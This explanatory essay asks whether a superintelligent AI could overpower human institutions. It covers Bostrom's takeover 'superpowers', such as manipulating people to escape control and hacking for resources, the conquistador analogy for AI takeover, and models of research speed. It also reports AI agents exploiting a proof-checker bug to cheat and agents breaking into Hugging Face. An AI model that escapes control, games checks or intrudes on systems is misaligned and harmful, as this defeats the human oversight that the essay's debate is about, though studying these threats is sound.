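# Could a superintelligent AI decide humanity's fate, and can its capabilities or values be predicted?

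## What would it mean for a superintelligence to decide humanity's fate?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts, not just individuals, at nearly every task people care about. By most accounts, nobody has built one yet. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if someone did. Some expect it to end human control over the future, and perhaps human life. Others think that human institutions (states, armies, firms, markets and scientific communities) could compete with it, or that nobody will build one. A related debate is about whether people can predict what such a system would be able to do and what goals it would pursue.

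The usual taxonomy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. Firms and scientific fields are weak versions of it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly cleverer, roughly as humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, which could not work out calculus however many there were or however long they had. Bostrom thought that any of these forms could in time build the others.

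Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a threshold for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. It would also work perhaps ten times faster, doing hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert labour in about one calendar year. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with better tools they could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies running at once.

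Nobody could stage this contest, and Genewein and colleagues present it as an informal aid. But it does rule out much of what is called superintelligence in headlines.

### Intelligence and power

The DeepMind characterisation leans on a formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its co-authors, published in 2007. They define intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more:

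$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over the tasks, and V is the agent's expected reward in a given task. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task, so each additional bit halves the task's weight. The sum cannot be computed exactly, but it defines intelligence as a matter of degree and ties it to success at many different goals, without reference to consciousness or resemblance to a person.

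Each task in that sum has its own fixed set of available moves, and the agent's score reflects how well it uses them. The score doesn't depend on how many ways the agent has to affect the actual world, but its power does. Power is control over what happens. It comes from money, access, legal authority, machinery and other people's cooperation as well as from cleverness, so a dull king has far more of it than a brilliant prisoner.

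The prisoner may persuade a guard to help, so intelligence can acquire power. The dispute is over how reliably it does so against organised opposition. The DeepMind bar doesn't quite settle this by definition, even though "virtually all tasks" presumably includes persuasion, business and military planning. Beating the best human team at planning a campaign with equal resources doesn't show that an AI could start with no army and defeat a state that has one. Genewein and colleagues leave the AI's interfaces with the world and the legal limits on it out of their analysis, and they insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

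### What "deciding" covers

Extinction is the plainest case of a superintelligence deciding humanity's fate. Another is disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Writers often group the two together. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents expect extinction or permanent disempowerment. These adherents describe routes ranging from a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative to a slow transfer of economic and political functions to AI.

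Probabilities quoted for human extinction can include other outcomes. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median AI researcher in surveys by the group AI Impacts sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". In the 2023 survey, however, the question covered similarly permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

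A third possibility, which gets less attention, is a good future that people did not choose. A superintelligence with good values might arrange a world in which everyone is healthy and safe, but which nobody could have arranged differently. In *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future over to AI even in this case, and reports that many others have lately said the same. He also thinks that once an aligned superintelligence exists (one with the values its makers intended), strong forces will push towards a handover, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. Whether such a future would be a loss at all depends on what people value, which cannot be settled by measuring AI systems.

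### The premises

The claim that a superintelligence will decide humanity's fate, and decide it badly, needs four things to be true:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its intelligence turns into power, enough to override human institutions.
3. Its values (what it tends to pursue across situations, with no claim that it feels anything) differ from those of the people who must live with the result.
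4. Nobody foresees the problem, or corrects it, in time.

Each premise takes the ones above it as given, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the four probabilities. Someone who gives every premise 80% arrives at about 41% for the conclusion, while someone who gives every premise 50% arrives at about 6%. Moderate disagreement about each premise therefore produces a large disagreement about the conclusion, which may partly explain why the debate is so heated.

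Splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can also make it look too improbable if the later probabilities aren't raised to reflect the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a system able to override states would presumably be hard to correct, so assuming it has that power should raise one's estimate that correction fails.

The camps that Amadori and colleagues describe also differ in which of these premises they accept. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept all of them. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" agree that superintelligence is coming and that it brings overwhelming power, but they expect its operators to keep control of it. The first state or company to build one would then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and a few humans would decide humanity's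 fate. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the military balance, so in effect they reject the premise that intelligence leads to power. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctrines overlap and that many experts don't commit to just one.

### Four things one might predict

The premise about foresight is ambiguous, because it could refer to a system's actions, the outcome it brings about, its capabilities (what it can do when it tries) or its values. For example, a client who hires a good trial lawyer can't predict which questions she will ask a witness, but he may still be fairly sure she will win. He knows from her record what kinds of case she can handle, and he has some idea whether she would betray him.

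People often can't predict what a smarter mind will do, but they may still be able to predict the outcome. That prediction depends on what they believe about the mind's capabilities and values. A client expects a good result because he believes his lawyer is both able and on his side. If he were sure of her ability but not her loyalty, he could predict that somebody would get what they wanted, but not who. Much of the argument about superintelligence has the same structure. Writers can consistently call the machine's actions unforeseeable and its victory certain, but they need to explain how they know its capabilities and values.

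### How the idea developed

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, set out the core idea in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion." He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later literature is about that condition.

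Ray Solomonoff discussed in 1985 how AI that improves AI might grow hyperbolically, an idea Genewein and colleagues credit to him. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and in theory the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Real systems reach limits well before that. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993). He expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that people could not foresee what would happen after it arrived.

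Bostrom's 2014 book gave the subject most of its present vocabulary, including the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, draws the starkest conclusion from this line of thought, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods.

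### Who holds which view at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the roughly 17-million-line formal proof the next day.

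Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, responded on 22 November with a post that began "Superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports his view that the remaining obstacles are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the longer extracts in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also doubted that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He attacked the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

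Wang sees systems that outsiders do not, so his view of how near they are deserves some weight. His only argument about loss of control is that the alternative is hard to imagine. Many sceptics think the obstacles he treats as residual, especially experimentation, are the slow part. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but complained that nothing in it suggests Meta itself will slow down or stop.

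Elon Musk took the proof to show that superintelligence had already arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces a reply to him from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another pointed to the driverless taxis already carrying passengers.

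LeCun seems right to object to Musk that a system which proves great theorems but cannot do a child's chores is not superhuman at virtually everything. His examples are much weaker evidence about how much power an AI could have, since it might gain a good deal without being able to drive a car. Forlini (2026) reports LeCun's view of extinction risk under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and hear.

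Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a view closer to Wang's. Hours before Wang's post, he proposed that laboratories agree on common limits to development, based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026).

At the end of 2026, the best AI models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays press accounts of new tests by the nonprofit METR. The models do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives lower estimates for real research work,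 where humans are still central and agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March.

### Why they disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tries to determine from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast whether these people differ over facts, predictions or values. Several language models together extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, and labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The study then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. The models judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both, compared with 37% of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 26% of pairs about its effect on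 human relationships.

On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The study pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. LeCun argues that a manipulative AI would have to get past its target's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart, and that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

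The guests of one podcast don't represent expert opinion as a whole, and a speaker who drew many conclusions appears in many pairs. The models also had to supply unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions, although two human coders checked the extracted reasoning for thirty speakers. Still, if the finding is roughly right, evidence could in principle narrow this dispute, which it could not do for a clash of values. In practice this may take a while, since Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing experts on AI risk examined their disagreements together for months and converged little.

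## Why might a superintelligence outthink human institutions?

Groups of people routinely solve problems that none of their members could alone, so a machine could be cleverer than every individual and still lose to a state or a scientific community. Those who expect the machine to win mostly argue that software can form groups too, with advantages that no human organisation can copy. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages, which all grow with more or faster computing power.

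### Six advantages of digital minds

One advantage is faster input and output. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds. A new minister needs weeks to read up on a department, whereas an AI could read the department's whole archive before its first meeting. Genewein and colleagues also relay a worry from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He thinks people form deep, general concepts because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything may not need such concepts and may never learn to form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts to some degree, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

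More computing power can also speed up thinking, by running one line of reasoning faster or many side by side. An organisation that thought at ten times human speed could fit almost three weeks of deliberation into a weekend's crisis. A larger working memory would help it coordinate. Lawyers, engineers and accountants divide up a project partly because nobody can keep all the documents in mind, and many mistakes happen where their work meets. A single AI could keep the contract, the drawings and the accounts in mind at once.

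AI systems can move from one computer to another, so an organisation made of them could upgrade its whole staff by buying better hardware, and could keep them all even if a building were destroyed. Exact copying probably matters more, because an operator can duplicate a program along with everything it has learned on the job. Training a human specialist takes years, but a company with one excellent AI engineer and enough computers could have ten thousand the same day, and switch them off when the work ran out.

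The copies can also learn from each other's experience. Records of what one copy did can help train the others, and identical copies can average the adjustments that training makes to each of them. In a human company, somebody has to write up a lesson from one branch, and people in the other branches have to read it, believe it and remember it. Still, Genewein and colleagues note that studying a record of someone else's decisions may not teach a system to decide well, because the record doesn't always show what caused what.

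Today's AI systems already read fast, memorise a great deal and run as many copies. Together these abilities could change how organisations are structured. A human director can talk to only a few people in a day, which is a large part of why companies and ministries have layers of managers. An AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. The benefits to a large organisation are still conjecture.

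### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes how the AI could use each one. Intelligence amplification would let it improve itself. Strategising would let it pursue distant goals despite opposition, and social manipulation would let it win support and escape human control. Hacking would let it steal computing power and money. Technology research would provide weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest.

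Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. This is a far higher standard than DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts, so a system could qualify as a superintelligence without having any superpowers. But a single superpower might be enough for an AI to get itself improved. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a participant suggested that an AI with extraordinary social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that one with a gift for business or hacking could raise the money to fund improvements.

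Another participant worried about an AI that makes trillions on the stock market. Somebody replied that people would shut the exchanges, or require trading in person and on paper, before letting one player dominate them. The reply is partly persuasive, because trading profits give power only while other people honour the trades, and institutions can change the rules when they are losing. But they would have to notice in time, and an AI that was also good at strategy and manipulation might prevent that.

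### A million copies at ten times human speed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The low end of this range makes a convenient example. One million copies at ten times human speed would do

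$$10^6 \times 10 = 10^7$$

person-years of thinking in a calendar year. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), the world had 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023. With a population of about 8.1 billion, that makes roughly 12 million researchers, so the copies would add about five-sixths of the world's research effort. Amodei also imagines 50 million geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every human one. That comes to 500 million person-years a year, or about forty times the world's researchers.

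The count of researchers is rough. Official figures include scientists and the managers and engineers who design and oversee research, but not technicians and support staff (OECD, 2026). *How many people in the world do research and development?* argues that an older UNESCO figure of 7.8 million, for 2013, must be an undercount because it used data only from G20 countries. Even if the true number today were twice the official one, a million copies would still equal two-fifths of it. The number of human researchers also grows by only 4.4% a year, doubling in about 16 years, while an operator with spare computers could double the number of AI researchers in an afternoon.

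The sum counts a year of AI thought as worth a year of a human researcher's, however many others are working on the same problem. In practice, people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Suppose that the yearly output of N researchers working side by side grows only as N to the power λ, where λ = 1 means no duplication and lower values mean more of it. Speed works differently, since someone who thinks ten times faster can build on her own results, as if she had ten years instead of one. If s is speed, then

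$$\text{output}=s\,N^{\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 for both groups, the copies produce 10 million units a year and the human researchers 12 million. With λ = 0.5 for both, the copies produce 10,000 and the humans about 3,500, because duplication reduces output more in the larger, slower group. But if the copies duplicate each other's work a little more than people do, so that their λ is 0.4 while the humans' stays at 0.5, they produce only about 2,500, less than the humans. These exponents are made up for illustration, and the model ignores experiments, which don't run faster when researchers think faster. Still, the result depends heavily on how different the copies' ideas are from one another.

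Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At its present growth rate, the world's research workforce would need 67 years to grow 18-fold. An operator could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that the growing difficulty of research may slow AI researchers only slightly, at least in the part of research that consists of thinking.

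Someone still has to pay for the computers. Each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing that a given task requires by a factor of about three. The product is 4.5, and Genewein and colleagues use four as a cautious figure for how much cheaper a fixed AI workload becomes each year. After t years, a workload that costs C₀ today would cost

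$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{4^{t}}$$

A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would thus cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Suppose each copy costs $100,000 a year to run at ten times human speed. A million copies would cost $100 billion a year, which few companies or states could pay, but three years later they would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year depending on the study, though competition between providers explains part of this. The record of falling costs for running trained models covers less than a decade, compared with six decades for hardware. These estimates also apply only to a fixed workload, based on what today's models can do. A more capable system may need far more computing per copy, and in a contest such as cyber-defence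 both sides would keep buying the newest system. Falling costs make it likely that a superintelligence would become numerous soon after somebody could afford to run it at all, but they don't show when the first copy would become affordable.

### Institutions as superhuman minds

A sceptic could argue that institutions are already superhuman minds. A modern research institution can handle problems that would defeat any single polymath, and some writers regard bureaucracies and markets as forms of artificial intelligence. Individual geniuses have not outwitted institutions for long. A fraudster may fool a regulator for years, and a brilliant general may win a campaign, but brilliant people mostly end up working for institutions. If cleverness were enough to control institutions, we would expect many more people to have done it.

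However, the failure of past geniuses to take over the world is weak evidence about what a superintelligence of the kind DeepMind describes could do. Those geniuses were single people, who tire, die and can be in only one place. Such a superintelligence would be more like a rival institution, and institutions do defeat one another. Human institutions deliberate slowly, much of what their members know never reaches the people who decide, and the members have careers and loyalties of their own. A million copies of one system might make decisions quickly, pool what they know and have the same goals.

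An AI institution might still have the weaknesses of human ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that as a group with fixed resources grows, it eventually has to devote more of them to coordination and communication. They think human groups are intelligent because their members work in parallel and specialise, which gives each member something different to contribute. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but each may have little to contribute that the others lack, and if they share a blind spot, adding more copies won't correct it. Specialisation in today's AI groups often means giving the same model different instructions, and nobody knows how much more such groups can achieve than their members could separately.

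Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and others (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly began using the trick on more unsolved problems. Some agents then acted as whistleblowers, pointing out the cheating to their peers, trying to alert the conference organisers and eventually staging a boycott. Paglieri's team thought the whistleblowers could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to sanction the cheats or call in the experimenters.

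Rapid sharing can spread a bad idea as efficiently as a good one, and a group of agents doesn't automatically act in unison, so AI collectives may need institutions of their own. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI group with internal conflicts could still outperform human organisations with worse conflicts. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated well enough to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

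A better reason for doubt is that human institutions would have AI too. Unlike the experts in DeepMind's threshold, a real government or company would have the best systems it could buy, perhaps only slightly weaker than the one it faced. The strength of the copies-and-speed argument therefore depends on how far ahead one system, or group of systems, could get.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The human species is the favourite example of intelligence leading to power. In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance not to muscles or teeth but to brains, which made complex social organisation possible. In his later book of the same title, he adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and warns that the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way.

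The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might instead resemble the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

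In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are not especially clever as individuals and owe their dominance to culture, which accumulates because each generation learns from the last and adds a little. He cites tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and far better only at learning from others. He also describes how the European explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, although Aboriginal people lived well there. The explorers ate the same fern, nardoo, as the local people but did not know how to prepare it safely.

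If Henrich is right, the comparison with chimpanzees overstates what raw intelligence can do, and a brilliant machine without culture might fare no better than the explorers. But an AI trained on human writing starts with a large part of humanity's culture. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* argued that if better transmission of culture made humans powerful, then more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval should make an AI very powerful, even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues also list these advantages.

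Another participant thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Someone replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Brains and culture probably grew together, so the comparison can't separate their contributions. It also overlooks that chimpanzees have accumulated very little culture, while a superintelligence would face institutions with thousands of years of it. Some of that knowledge may not be in anything the superintelligence has read, just as Burke and Wills lacked the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo.

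### The conquistadors

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI starting with few resources might not need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world. He describes three small forces that quickly conquered large regions without it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

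Better weapons and armour helped the Europeans conquer Mexico, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have done it. He attributes the rest of the Europeans' success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thinks they had gained from earlier conquests and first contacts.

Many readers thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause of the conquests. One long comment argued that smallpox and other European diseases had shattered American societies, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and set off the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. Disease is a weaker explanation for Mexico, where by Kokotajlo's account smallpox spread after Cortés had held the emperor hostage, and killed people on all sides. Disease played no part in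 Afonso's success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Before reading them, he had written down his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, where he guessed that guns had mattered less than steel armour and horses.

Local allies are a bigger complication. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo centres his argument on these alliances. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all its opponents together.

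A commenter on that talk replied that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and looking for allies. On this view, the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs, were using him as much as he was using them. The Spanish also left most native power structures in place at first and took a very long time to gain direct control.

The conquests show that a small newcomer can overturn large states when its opponents are divided, as human institutions are. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because nobody thinks the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to experience, which a new AI would lack unless it could reason its way to the same skill. The AI would also need many people to act for it, so Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the side with the advisers wins and the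 advisers gradually become the real rulers.

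## How much does more intelligence help when physical work takes time?

The comparison between a million AI copies and the world's researchers counted only thinking. Someone also has to make a new drug, give it to patients and watch for side effects, and building a new weapon takes metal, machine tools and tests. If those steps take as long as they do now, the million copies could spend most of their time waiting, however brilliant they are.

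### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses an idea from economics to ask how much an AI would have to wait for physical work. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much the result improves when intelligence is added and everything else stays fixed. These returns can start high and then fall almost to nothing. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots.

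He names five factors that limit what intelligence can do. Physical processes take time. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much better than people do. Humans impose limits through laws, habits and governments. Finally, physical laws rule out some things, such as travelling faster than light.

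Human limits differ from the others because they constrain only an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes a system that would not break laws or harm people to get results. A misaligned AI might not wait for a regulator's approval, although its cell cultures would not grow any faster. His forecasts for medicine are therefore a poor guide to how much law and custom would slow a hostile system.

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI a lot at first, then less as it finds ways around them. It might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator or improve how clinical trials work. In biology, he guesses, AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more and better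 researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also come long after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes.

The CRISPR story is good evidence that existing knowledge contains unused ideas, but CRISPR is an idea that worked, and many other promising ideas fail in the laboratory. A smarter researcher would still have to test them unless she could tell in advance which ones would fail. Amodei accepts a version of this point. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments need a minimum number of rounds and each round takes time.

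In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no workaround. Nobody can be confident of that, but a workaround may itself take years to build. In the contest between an AI and human institutions, how long a delay lasts matters as much as whether it eventually ends.

### Thinkism and the round ball

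Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had earlier made the argument more bluntly in his Technium essay *Thinkism*. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He called the mistake behind the scenario "thinkism", the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking hard enough. He argued that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

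Protein folding has since turned out to be more of a thinking problem than Kelly's argument would suggest. AlphaFold can now predict protein structures, a problem that had defeated researchers for decades. But it learned from structures that laboratories had measured, and predicting a structure is only one step towards a drug. Kelly was also too strict about colliders, since old data can contain things that nobody has noticed. He did expect AI to speed up science, but he argued that it wouldn't do so instantly. An AI that needed ten years instead of ten days to develop a decisive weapon would give people much more warning, but it could still succeed.

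François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, expects diminishing returns for a different reason. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He concedes that individual people aren't quite at the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

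How much a perfect reasoner could gain from a set of data depends on how much of the useful information people already extract. For example, if a person extracts 90% of it, a perfect reasoner could extract only a ninth more, but if the person extracts 1%, a perfect reasoner could extract a hundred times as much. Nobody knows how much people extract on the problems that matter for gaining power, and the share probably varies a lot from problem to problem.

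The programmer Alex Towell makes this objection in a blog post, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He grants that people are close to the best possible at learning from few examples, but argues that they are far from it on problems where hundreds of variables interact. People can keep only about seven things in mind, and although a notebook lets them store five hundred, they still have to think about a few at a time. Towell's example is again AlphaFold, which succeeded where people with supercomputers and notebooks had not. That success counts against the claim that tools already give people most of what machines have, though one case can't show how many problems are like protein folding.

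Smith thinks Chollet may be right about the bound, but that it might not matter much. People could still build more data centres and run more copies of an AI. AI might also collect practical knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines using many small, unwritten tricks spread across its workforce. Smith suggests that AI could learn such tricks from sensors and recordings of people at work, then quickly propose improvements. If so, and if people let it observe them, an AI could acquire some of the unwritten knowledge that the explorers Burke and Wills lacked.

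### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones turns these arguments into a model that yields numbers. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Progress depends on how much gets done at each task:

$$\dot Z=\zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta},\qquad \theta<0$$

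Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as the speed of a chip or the survival of patients, and Ż is how fast it improves. The term r(j) is the output at task j, and ζ is a constant. Past progress makes the next step easier if the exponent φ is above zero and harder if it is below zero.

The parameter θ sets the strength of bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the bracket would be an ordinary average, and high output at one task could make up for poor output at another. When θ is below zero, the bracket depends mostly on the weakest tasks. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which computer scientists also use to calculate the speed of a system from the speeds of its parts. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, and output at one of them rises without limit, their harmonic mean only approaches 2.

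Machines do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest. Jones also defines C, the cost advantage of machines at the tasks they do:

$$C=\frac{M/\mu}{H/w}$$

Here M is the average productivity of the machines and μ is what they cost, while H is human productivity and w is the wage. So C = 100 means that a dollar spent on AI gets a hundred times as much done as a dollar spent on people. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between tasks so as to make the fastest progress. Jones's solution for the rate of progress, his equation 8, then implies that the speed-up over AI that merely matches human cost (C = 1) is

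$$S=\left[\gamma\,C^{\theta/(1-\theta)}+(1-\gamma)\right]^{(1-\theta)/\theta}$$

At θ = −1 this simplifies to

$$S=\left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{C}}+(1-\gamma)\right]^{-2}$$

The following figures are arithmetic from this formula, not results that Jones reports.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Speed-up at C = 10 | Speed-up at C = 100 | Speed-up at unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
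| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | unlimited |

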